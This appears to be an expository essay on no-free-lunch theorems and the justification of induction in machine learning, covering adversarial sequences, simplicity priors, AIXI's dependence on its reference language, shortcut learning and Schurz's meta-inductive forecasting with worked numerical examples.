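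Both sides' objections are correct. The uniform average can't show that all methods are equally good in practice, and in 1996 Wolpert explicitly denied claiming this. But the fact that the world has regularities can't show that a particular method is better, because someone could cite the same fact in favour of a method that makes the opposite predictions.

### Failure without an average

Other no-free-lunch results don't need an average. Belot's *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) studies learners that see an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each digit before it appears. By the simplest of the paper's several standards, a learner succeeds if its predictions are all correct from some point on.

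For any such learner, we can construct a sequence that it always gets wrong by making each digit the opposite of its prediction. Take a learner that predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, or 1 if there is a tie. At the start there is a tie, so it predicts 1, and we make the first digit 0. Now 0 is more common, so it predicts 0, and we make the second digit 1. The digits are tied again, so the cycle repeats and the sequence continues 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The learner gets every digit of this obvious pattern wrong, whereas a learner that expected the digits to alternate would get every digit after the first right.

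The same construction works for more sophisticated learners. If a computer can run a learner, it can also run a program that generates a sequence on which that learner fails, and a second learner that contained this program would predict the sequence perfectly. Belot quotes the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made this argument decades ago, and a textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David that states a similar result for labelled examples. The table of four inputs is a small example. Whatever a learner predicts about the two unseen inputs, both predictions are wrong in one of the four possibilities, and a learner that made the opposite predictions would get both right.

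Belot also proves that a learner fails on far more sequences than it succeeds on. Once a learner has stopped making mistakes, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence, so each sequence it succeeds on is fixed by some finite beginning. We can number these beginnings first, second, third and so on, but there are too many failures to number this way. If we consider only sequences that a computer could generate, we can number both kinds, but failures are still far more common by a subtler mathematical measure.

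Even so, some learners are better than others. Belot shows that for any learner there is another that succeeds wherever the first does and in other cases too, so no learner is best. Suppose one learner always predicts 1 and another always predicts that the next digit will differ from the last. A third learner could start with the first method and switch to the other whenever it makes a mistake. It would succeed on every sequence that either of them would eventually get right, so by this standard it is better than both.

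The combined learner can make more mistakes than the learner it improves on. If the sequence is a single 0 followed by endless 1s, the learner that always predicts 1 makes one mistake. The combined learner makes the same mistake, switches to expecting a change, makes a second mistake when 1 follows 1, and then goes back to predicting 1 for good. One extra error in an endless sequence doesn't affect whether a learner succeeds in Belot's sense, but it could matter to someone who has to act on the early predictions.

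Every learner that a computer can run fails some test, so critics can infer little about how a language model reasons merely from finding a test that it fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen wrote the HANS sentences to defeat models that rely on word overlap, much as we constructed the alternating sequence to defeat a learner that relies on the more common digit. HANS is more informative than an arbitrary hostile test because its sentences are ordinary English, which a system said to understand English should handle. Critics who use such a test therefore depend on a judgment about which environments matter.

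*The roots of rationality*, by Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, applies the same lesson to people and connects it with ecological rationality. Any assumption a learner relies on will mislead it in some environment. The theorems may not apply to people in exactly the same form, though. They concern fixed procedures that turn data into predictions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that everyday human reasoning may not be such a procedure.

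### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no method that works from data alone can succeed everywhere. But they point out that many standard methods also need a second input, which they call a model. This is a set of assumptions about the problem, such as a list of candidate rules, not a language model. The user supplies a different model for each problem. We can then ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it receives.

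The simplest method of this kind picks the candidate rule with the fewest errors on the training examples. Its expected error rate exceeds that of the best candidate by at most

√(ln K ÷ 2n),

where K is the number of candidates, ln is the natural logarithm and n is the number of examples. With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this comes to about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The guarantee holds whatever the target function is. A method that picks the candidate with the *most* training errors has the reverse guarantee, that it will end up close to the worst candidate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald give a similar guarantee for a simple form of cross-validation. They conclude that cross-validation is better justified than its opposite, relative to the methods on the list.

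This result is compatible with Wolpert's theorem. If coin flips decided the correct answers to a million questions, and 1,000 unrelated rules each answered all of them, the best rule would be right about 50.2% of the time and the worst about 49.8%. It would be easy to pick a rule close to the best, but doing so would barely improve on guessing. The guarantee is useful only if some candidates are much better than others, which almost never happens with coin flips.

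A more important limitation for shortcuts is that the guarantee assumes the training examples and the later cases come independently from the same source, which rules out a distribution shift. If detecting cows by grass and detecting them by shape both fit the photographs from farms, the method may pick either rule. The guarantee doesn't apply to photographs from the beach, so we can't use it to determine which rule is the shortcut.

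The guarantee also gives us no reason to trust the list of candidates. David Hume raised an older version of this problem in the eighteenth century. He argued that when we infer the future from the past, we assume that nature is uniform. We can't support that assumption by pointing out that nature has been uniform so far, because that would be another inference from past to future. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that Hume had confused the claim that every such inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as everyone having a mother doesn't mean that one woman is everyone's mother.

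Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly hold that people who use a machine learning method need to show only that their model suits the problem at hand, not that the world as a whole suits the method. For example, a biologist who wants to label photographs of animals may have good reasons to include rules about shape, and these reasons don't depend on any theory about all possible environments. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that such reasons rest on earlier inferences, which rest on further assumptions, so they don't claim to have solved Hume's problem.

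They also acknowledge that their account fits neural networks less well than it fits a list of candidates. A large network can represent almost any rule, so knowing which rules it could learn does little to predict which it will learn. That depends partly on the training procedure, which leads the network to some of the rules that fit the data and not to others. We can't neatly separate a method that deserves our trust from a model that someone chose. This kind of justification is therefore hardest to give for language models, which are large neural networks.

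### What Wolpert took the theorems to show

Wolpert's 2020 account is closer to his critics than the slogan that all methods are equal would suggest. He writes that the theorems should "in no sense" be read as advocating a uniform distribution, which he uses as a mathematical tool. He puts more emphasis on the formula that determines how well a method does:

expected score = sum over all target functions f of P(f) × score on f,

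where P(f) is the probability of each target function. The calculation with four inputs is an example. Predicting 1 for both unseen inputs has the scores 2, 1, 1 and 0, and multiplying them by the weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 gives 1.6. The scores depend only on the method and the weights only on the world. A method does well if its high scores fall on the target functions that are likely to come up. Wolpert's example is the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have spent thousands of person-years on it, and have presumably ended up with methods that suit the kinds of route people want to plan.

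He still denies that mathematics alone can justify cross-validation. Guarantees like the one above assume a fixed target function and average over the samples that might be drawn from it. A researcher instead has one known sample and an unknown target. Wolpert argues that researchers can't use the guarantees to conclude anything about errors on unseen inputs, given their sample, unless they also assume something about which targets are likely. He thinks scientists make such an assumption whenever they trust a theory because it predicted new results. Hardly anyone disputes the assumption, but nobody has managed to state it precisely.

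Two methods can have the same average performance even if one loses by one point on each of ten targets and wins by ten points on another. Someone who mainly wants to avoid large losses would prefer that method, because it never loses by more than one point. Wolpert speculates that cross-validation might be better than its opposite in this way, but he doesn't prove it.

If every environment counts equally, Wolpert's theorem rules out any ranking of methods by their average error on unseen cases. It still allows a ranking over a smaller class of environments, and that ranking may not require weighting the environments. Suppose we have some reason to rule out the case where both unseen inputs have the label 0. In the remaining three cases, predicting 1 for both gets 2, 1 and 1 right, while predicting 0 for both gets 0, 1 and 1. Predicting 1 is better in one case and never worse, however likely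 each case is. Similarly, shape is at least as good as location in every environment where stars keep their label wherever they appear. Ranking the rules this way is compatible with the theorem, but anyone who does so has to justify leaving out the other environments, such as the control panel where position carries the message.

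## Simplicity and past success as general standards

Anyone who leaves some environments out of a comparison has to justify it. Two common justifications, that a rule is simpler than its rivals and that it has a better record, don't refer to any particular environment. Both standards have exact mathematical versions, so we can check whether either ranks rules without a hidden choice of environment.

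### Weighting rules by their length

The usual mathematical measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, or K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints a given piece of data. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, compare a string of a million 1s, which has a very short description ("one million ones"), with the results of a million coin tosses, which probably need a description about a million bits long. The complexity of a labelling rule is likewise the length of the shortest program that prints the right labels when given the inputs.

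In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this idea to decide how much weight a possibility deserves before anyone has seen data. The weight is roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit in the shortest program halves it. These weights would help the learner in the previous section, which had seen two of four inputs, both labelled 1. The program lengths in this table are invented.

| Correct labels of the unseen inputs | Shortest program | Weight | Probability |
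| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 67% |
| 1 and 0 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 8% |
| 0 and 1 | 6 bits | 1/64 | 8% |
| 0 and 0 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 17% |

Predicting 1 for both inputs now gets 1.5 labels right on average, while predicting 0 for both gets 0.5. When all four possibilities counted equally, both predictions averaged 1.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that this works in general. For any fixed number of unseen inputs, some learning method has an expected error rate below 50% if it has seen enough other inputs. Their proof relies on a single easy case, in which every label so far has been 1 and the learner predicts 1 for the rest. The labelling that is 1 everywhere keeps at least a fixed minimum weight however many inputs there are. A labelling with an exception among the unseen inputs becomes less probable as the number of inputs grows, because its program has to specify where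 the exception is. In all other cases the learner can do at least as well as guessing. Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak", since an error rate of 49.99% would satisfy it.

They get a stronger result for a method that picks the simplest rule consistent with the training examples. If those examples are a small random sample of all the inputs, the error rate on the rest is at most about 2K/m, where K is the complexity of the correct rule and m is the number of examples. With a 500-bit rule and 100,000 examples, that is about 1%. No computer can carry out the method exactly, because no program can compute the complexity of every string, but ordinary compression software gives an approximation.

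### Why simple rules often work

The simplicity weighting helps only if the problems people face tend to have short solutions. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that these problems do. At most about one in 500,000 strings of a given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. An average over all possible problems is therefore almost entirely over problems without any pattern.

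To show that real data are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained classifiers to compress the labels in standard datasets. Suppose each of 50,000 pictures belongs to one of ten categories. Listing the labels directly takes about 3.3 bits per picture, or 166,000 bits in total. If a classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 each time, a suitable code needs only 0.15 bits per picture, or 7,600 bits. The classifier must be described too, so this method saves space only if that description takes less than about 158,000 bits. They achieved large savings on image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried, which would be practically impossible if the labels were random.

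Neural networks also seem to lean towards simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned each sequence a probability that fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even GPT-2 models with random weights, which hadn't learned from any text, produced repetitive sequences more often than chance would. In another experiment, the researchers turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small images with one pixel for each column. Networks designed for photographs learned to classify these images well, although neighbouring pixels had no special connection.

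The simplicity weighting also extends the guarantee from the previous section for a learner that chooses from a list of candidate rules. In the version that Goldblum and colleagues use, every program is on the list, and a longer program pays a larger penalty. With probability 1 − δ, the error rate on new cases exceeds the rate on the training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) ÷ 2m).

For a 1,000-bit rule, a million examples and a probability of 99%, this comes to about 1.9 percentage points. One advantage is that the user no longer has to list the candidates. But like the earlier guarantee, this one doesn't cover a distribution shift.

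Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner with a preference for simple solutions can handle a wide range of problems. They combined a small image network, which did better on small datasets, with a large one, which did better on large datasets, and penalized reliance on the large one. The combination did well on both dataset sizes. This is good evidence that people don't need a different kind of learner for every task. But the evidence comes from a particular class of environments, because researchers presumably collected these datasets hoping to find a pattern.

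### Simple in which language?

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so researchers choose a reference language, or more precisely a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each such language can simulate any other with a translation program, so the complexity of any piece of data differs between two languages by at most the length of the translator.

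This difference is negligible for a rule that takes a million bits to write down, but it can change which of two short rules is shorter. Suppose it takes 100 bits to translate between a language with built-in commands for positions and one with built-in commands for outlines. The lengths below are invented, but no rule's length differs by more than 100 bits between the two languages.

| | Language with commands for positions | Language with commands for outlines |
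| --- | --- | --- |
| Classify stars and moons by location | 20 bits | 70 bits |
| Classify stars and moons by shape | 60 bits | 30 bits |
| Weight of location compared with shape | About a trillion to 1 | About 1 to a trillion |

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concedes that someone can choose a reference language that predicts any given continuation of a short sequence. This dependence on the language disappears as the sequence gets longer. The treatise therefore suggests placing existing knowledge, perhaps even all scientific knowledge, before the new data, so that the sequence is never short. This is a sensible reply for a scientist with plenty of relevant background knowledge, but the choice between rules then depends heavily on that knowledge, which comes from particular environments.

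One could try to identify a natural reference language, for instance by requiring that a short program can translate it into some standard language, but this only moves the choice to the standard language, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. Fauriat cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman's similar observation that people who expect the future to resemble the past must already have chosen the respects in which it will.

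The choice of language matters even more for a system that acts. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, considers every environment a computer could simulate, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a bad choice of language can make AIXI perform very badly. For a predictor like Solomonoff's, a change of language raises the limit on its errors by at most a constant. The predictor observes what happens next whatever it predicted, so it can recover from a bad start, whereas AIXI observes only the consequences of the actions it takes.

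Leike and Hutter construct weights that make AIXI follow any rule of behaviour they choose. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, and AIXI gives a probability of about 91% to a world that gives no further reward once AIXI breaks the rule. The other 9% goes to its usual mixture of worlds. Breaking the rule can then be worth at most 0.09, so AIXI follows the rule as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.1 from doing so. While AIXI obeys, the world that punishes disobedience looks exactly like the usual mixture, so AIXI never gets any evidence against it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good method of exploration can reduce the problem, because the agent then sometimes tries actions that seem worse under its current beliefs.

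The same construction undermines a general measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI scores highest when the measure uses AIXI's own weights. With other weights, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and any computable rule of behaviour can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. How agents rank by their performance in simple environments therefore depends on the chosen language as much as on the agents.

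### When the shortcut is the simpler rule

Even if everyone agreed on a language for measuring simplicity, the simplest rule that fits the data might be the shortcut. A program that detects green pixels is probably much shorter than one that recognises a cow from any angle. If both label every farm photograph correctly, a preference for simplicity favours the green-pixel program.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which the inputs are the 16 strings of four binary digits, 0000 to 1111, and the correct label is always the first digit. If a learner sees labels for only the first eight strings, 0000 to 0111, every label is 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. But if the learner sees a random selection, the simplest rule that fits is very likely "copy the first digit". With eight strings drawn at random, the chance that they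 all begin with 0 is only 1 in 12,870.

This supports the reply that more varied data solve the problem. A program that uses a shortcut to label every picture correctly has to list the exceptions, so each exception makes the program longer. Suppose the shape rule for cows takes 5,000 bits more than the grass rule, and specifying one exception in a collection of a million pictures takes about 20 bits. At 250 exceptions, the grass rule and its list are together as long as the shape rule. With more exceptions, the shape rule is the simpler way to get every label right.

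However, the exceptions may share a pattern. If they are all cows on beaches, the rule "grass or sand" could be much shorter than a list of exceptions and also shorter than the shape rule, so adding beach pictures would replace one shortcut with another. Someone would have to add pictures of cows in snow, in barns and on roads until describing all the backgrounds took longer than describing the animal. Pictures of beaches and fields without cows would also help.

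Lattimore and Hutter's learner avoids this because its training examples are selected at random from all the inputs it will later face. A random selection of farm photographs, however large, contains no cows on beaches. The reply succeeds only if the data vary in the ways that later cases will, so the tester has to know or guess how later cases will vary.

Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't measure how long a program takes to run, so a rule can count as simple even if a network can't easily learn or use it. Some short programs repeat a step many times. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can't do this without limit because it performs a bounded amount of computation for each input. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents transformers from using many simple algorithms that would generalise well. They cite Liu and colleagues, who found that on problems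 that call for such algorithms, transformers learn shortcuts that generalise poorly.

### Learning from track records

Trusting the method with the best record seems to avoid the question of what is simple, but it also runs into Hume's problem, because the claim that past success predicts future success itself rests on past success. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, in *In Search for Optimal Methods* (2023), repeats Wesley Salmon's point that someone who expects every pattern to reverse could argue just as circularly. Their method has always failed, so they would expect it to succeed next time.

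Schurz tries to escape the circle by proving that one way of combining methods does almost as well as the best of them, whatever happens. This is a weaker claim than that any method will be reliable. He calls the approach meta-induction because it is induction from the success of methods rather than directly from events. People do something similar when they give more weight to whichever of two disagreeing doctors has been right more often.

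The standard version is the exponentially weighted forecaster. In each round, every method makes a prediction and the forecaster predicts a weighted average. Then the event occurs and each prediction gets a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the true value. A method whose losses so far add up to L has the weight

e^(−ηL),

where η is a number that controls how quickly the forecaster reacts.

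Suppose an almanac and a weather model each forecast the chance of rain on 100 days. The almanac's average loss is 0.6 a day and the model's is 0.2. For two methods and 100 days, a suitable η is 0.235. The table shows what the forecaster would predict on a day when the almanac gives a 20% chance of rain and the model gives 80%.

| Days of past forecasts | Share of the weight on the model | Combined forecast |
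| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 63% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |
| 99 | More than 99.9% | 80% |

Following whichever method is ahead can fail badly. If one method always predicts 1 and another always predicts 0, following the leader amounts to predicting the more common digit so far. As in the previous section, that is wrong every time on the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, although each method is right half the time. The weighted forecaster stays close to 0.5 and loses about 0.53 a round, only slightly more than the 0.5 each method loses.

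### The guarantee and its proof

The difference between the forecaster's loss and that of the best single method is called regret. With n methods and T rounds, the average regret per round is at most

√(ln(n) ÷ 2T).

The proof follows the total weight of the methods, which starts at n because each begins with a weight of 1. At the end, the total is at least the weight of the best method, e^(−η × loss of the best method). Each round also multiplies the total by at most e^(−η × forecaster's loss + η²/8). Combining these limits over T rounds gives

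total regret ≤ ln(n)/η + ηT/8.

The first term is the loss from reacting too slowly, and the second is the loss from reacting too strongly. Their sum is smallest when η = √(8 ln(n)/T), and dividing this minimum by T gives the bound.

The proof requires losses between 0 and 1 and a convex loss function, meaning that the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the separate losses. Distance and squared distance are both convex. The forecaster has to know T in advance to choose the best η. If it doesn't, it can lower η as the rounds go by, and Schurz gives a bound of 1.77 × √(ln(n)/T) for that case.

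| Methods | Rounds | Maximum average regret, T known | Maximum average regret, T unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 100 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.085 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.21 |

The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of methods, so including a million of them raises it only a little. It also holds without any assumption about the events, which can follow a law, change without warning or be chosen by an opponent who is trying to fool the forecaster.

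The guarantee covers only accessible methods, those whose predictions and records the forecaster can see. If ten methods all predict 0.5 for every coin toss, each loses 0.5 a round, and the forecaster may too. Schurz says the best method may only be "the best of a bad lot". He also accepts that meta-induction can't succeed without competent methods, so someone still has to find them.

Meta-induction does not by itself favour learning from experience over other ways of predicting. If a clairvoyant had the best record, the forecaster would soon follow the clairvoyant. Schurz argues that ordinary induction deserves our trust because it has done better than its rivals, and that the guarantee makes it legitimate to appeal to this record. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, thinks the argument largely succeeds, but that at best it justifies following scientific methods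 for now, since it would favour another method if that method came to have a better record.

### Averages, feedback and tied records

Some questions don't allow an averaged answer. A classifier that must output either "cow" or "not a cow" can't give 70% of one and 30% of the other. Sterkenburg explains that an opponent who knows the classifier's choice in advance could then make it wrong every time, even if one of the available methods was right at least half the time. A forecaster can get the same bound on its expected loss by choosing its answer at random, in proportion to the weights, but only if the events don't depend on its random choice. Schurz considers that assumption unacceptable in an answer to Hume, though it is often reasonable in practice.

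The bound also assumes that after each round the forecaster learns how every method did, including those whose advice it mostly ignored. Someone who tries one restaurant each evening lacks this information about the others. Schurz notes that the forecaster can still succeed if it learns only the result of the action it chose, provided it gives every option some weight regardless of past success, though the bound becomes slightly worse. If nobody reports the right answers, as often happens after a classifier is deployed, the forecaster has no records to compare.

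Even complete feedback can't distinguish between rules that have always agreed. If the grass rule and the shape rule have both labelled every farm photograph correctly, they have equal weights when the first beach photograph arrives. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a more extreme example when he invented the word "grue" for things that are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. A method that predicts normally until tomorrow and then predicts the opposite has the same record today as the normal method.

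Schurz replies that nobody has actually used such methods, so they have no real track records. For people who want to allow them anyway, he reports a mathematical result. A suitable forecaster that tracks only the basic methods can, in the long run, match any combination that switches between those methods, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This limits prediction errors after the methods begin to disagree, but it doesn't show which method to trust for the first beach photograph.

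### Wolpert's objection

A guarantee that holds for every possible sequence of events seems to contradict the no-free-lunch theorems. In an exchange Schurz recounts, Wolpert objects that for any weighting of the possible worlds under which meta-induction does well, there is another under which the opposite strategy does equally well.

The earlier methods "always 1" and "always 0" show how both claims can be true. The opposite strategy here predicts 1 minus the weighted forecaster's prediction. The table shows the average loss per round over 100 rounds.

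| Events | Weighted forecaster | Opposite strategy | Best single method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| All 1s | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0 |
| Average over all possible sequences | 0.50 | 0.50 | Not a single method |

The opposite strategy makes up for its occasional huge losses with small gains on many irregular sequences. Meta-induction guarantees that the forecaster never falls far behind the best method, though its average over all sequences may be no better. Wolpert had speculated that cross-validation might have a similar advantage, and Schurz considers that idea close to his own. A forecaster that can see the opposite strategy's predictions can also treat that strategy as a third method and follow it whenever it does well.

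Schurz also argues that the theorems depend on giving every sequence of events the same probability. Under this assumption, the infinite sequences on which meta-induction clearly beats inferior methods have a total probability of zero, although there are uncountably many of them. Schurz thinks we shouldn't rule out in advance the worlds where intelligent prediction has a chance of succeeding.

Wolpert denies that he needs this assumption, because one can also get a no-free-lunch result by averaging over all possible weightings of the sequences. Schurz replies, much as Sterkenburg and Grünwald objected, that treating all weightings equally is another uniform assumption, one level up. He illustrates this with an event whose probability of being 1 is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and so averages one half. The reply is right, but the illustration covers only a single event. If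 the same unknown probability governed a series of independent events, the probability of another 1 after nine 1s would be 10/11, so one could learn from past events.

According to Schurz, Wolpert accuses him of recommending a different assumption, that every overall proportion of 1s is equally likely, and objects that this assumption conflicts with thousands of physics experiments. Schurz replies that he doesn't recommend it, and the proof of the bound supports him, since it doesn't assign probabilities to the events. The choice of methods and loss function still matters, but someone can choose both without knowing which environment they are in.

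### When the environment changes

Proponents of ecological rationality judge each heuristic by how well it fits an environment. In *Cognitive success* (2014), Schurz asks what happens when the environment changes. A heuristic that suited the old environment may not suit the new one, so people need a way to choose again.

Gigerenzer and his colleague Peter Todd offer rules for this choice, but Schurz finds them hard to apply or unreliable. One is to use name recognition when it is right more than half the time. People usually learn how often it is right only after using it, and even then they should prefer a better method if they have one. Another rule is to use take-the-best when the cues carry mostly the same information and differ greatly in validity. But Schurz and Paul Thorn built environments with such overlapping cues in which weighting all of them worked better, and others with little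 overlap in which take-the-best worked better.

Ecological rationality therefore faces a dilemma. If there were a complete list of rules of the form "in this environment, use this heuristic", following the list would be the best strategy everywhere, and rationality would be universal. Mathematical results rule out such a list for all environments and all possible methods. But if there were no fairly general way to choose a heuristic, it would be hard to explain how people manage so well in changing environments.

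Schurz and Thorn propose using locally adapted heuristics to make predictions and meta-induction to combine those predictions according to each heuristic's track record. If someone discovers a better way of choosing heuristics in certain environments, it should become another method that meta-induction combines, rather than a replacement for meta-induction. Adding an eleventh method raises the maximum average regret over 100 rounds only slightly, from 0.107 to 0.109.

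Whether people choose this way is less clear. In Lieder and Griffiths' experiment with bank loans, participants chose between strategies better than chance but didn't measurably improve over 30 decisions. They seem to have used features of the problems, which a forecaster that looks only at track records would ignore. Schurz compares his proposal with theories that people have both fast, automatic processes and slower, deliberate ones, but he admits the fit isn't perfect.

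Old records can also slow a forecaster's response to a change. Suppose a forecaster combines the grass rule and the shape rule over 2,000 photographs, using the best η for that number. The first 1,000 are all from farms, where the grass rule is always right and the shape rule makes 50 errors, so the grass rule ends up with 93% of the weight. The rest come from a beach, where the grass rule is always wrong and the shape rule is always right. The two rules reach equal weights only after 50 beach photographs, and the shape rule reaches 93% after another 50.

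A forecaster could respond faster by starting over whenever it detected a change, but it would then have less time to learn. With 10 methods and an environment that lasts only 20 rounds, the bound on average regret is 0.24, which may be larger than the difference between a good heuristic and a bad one.
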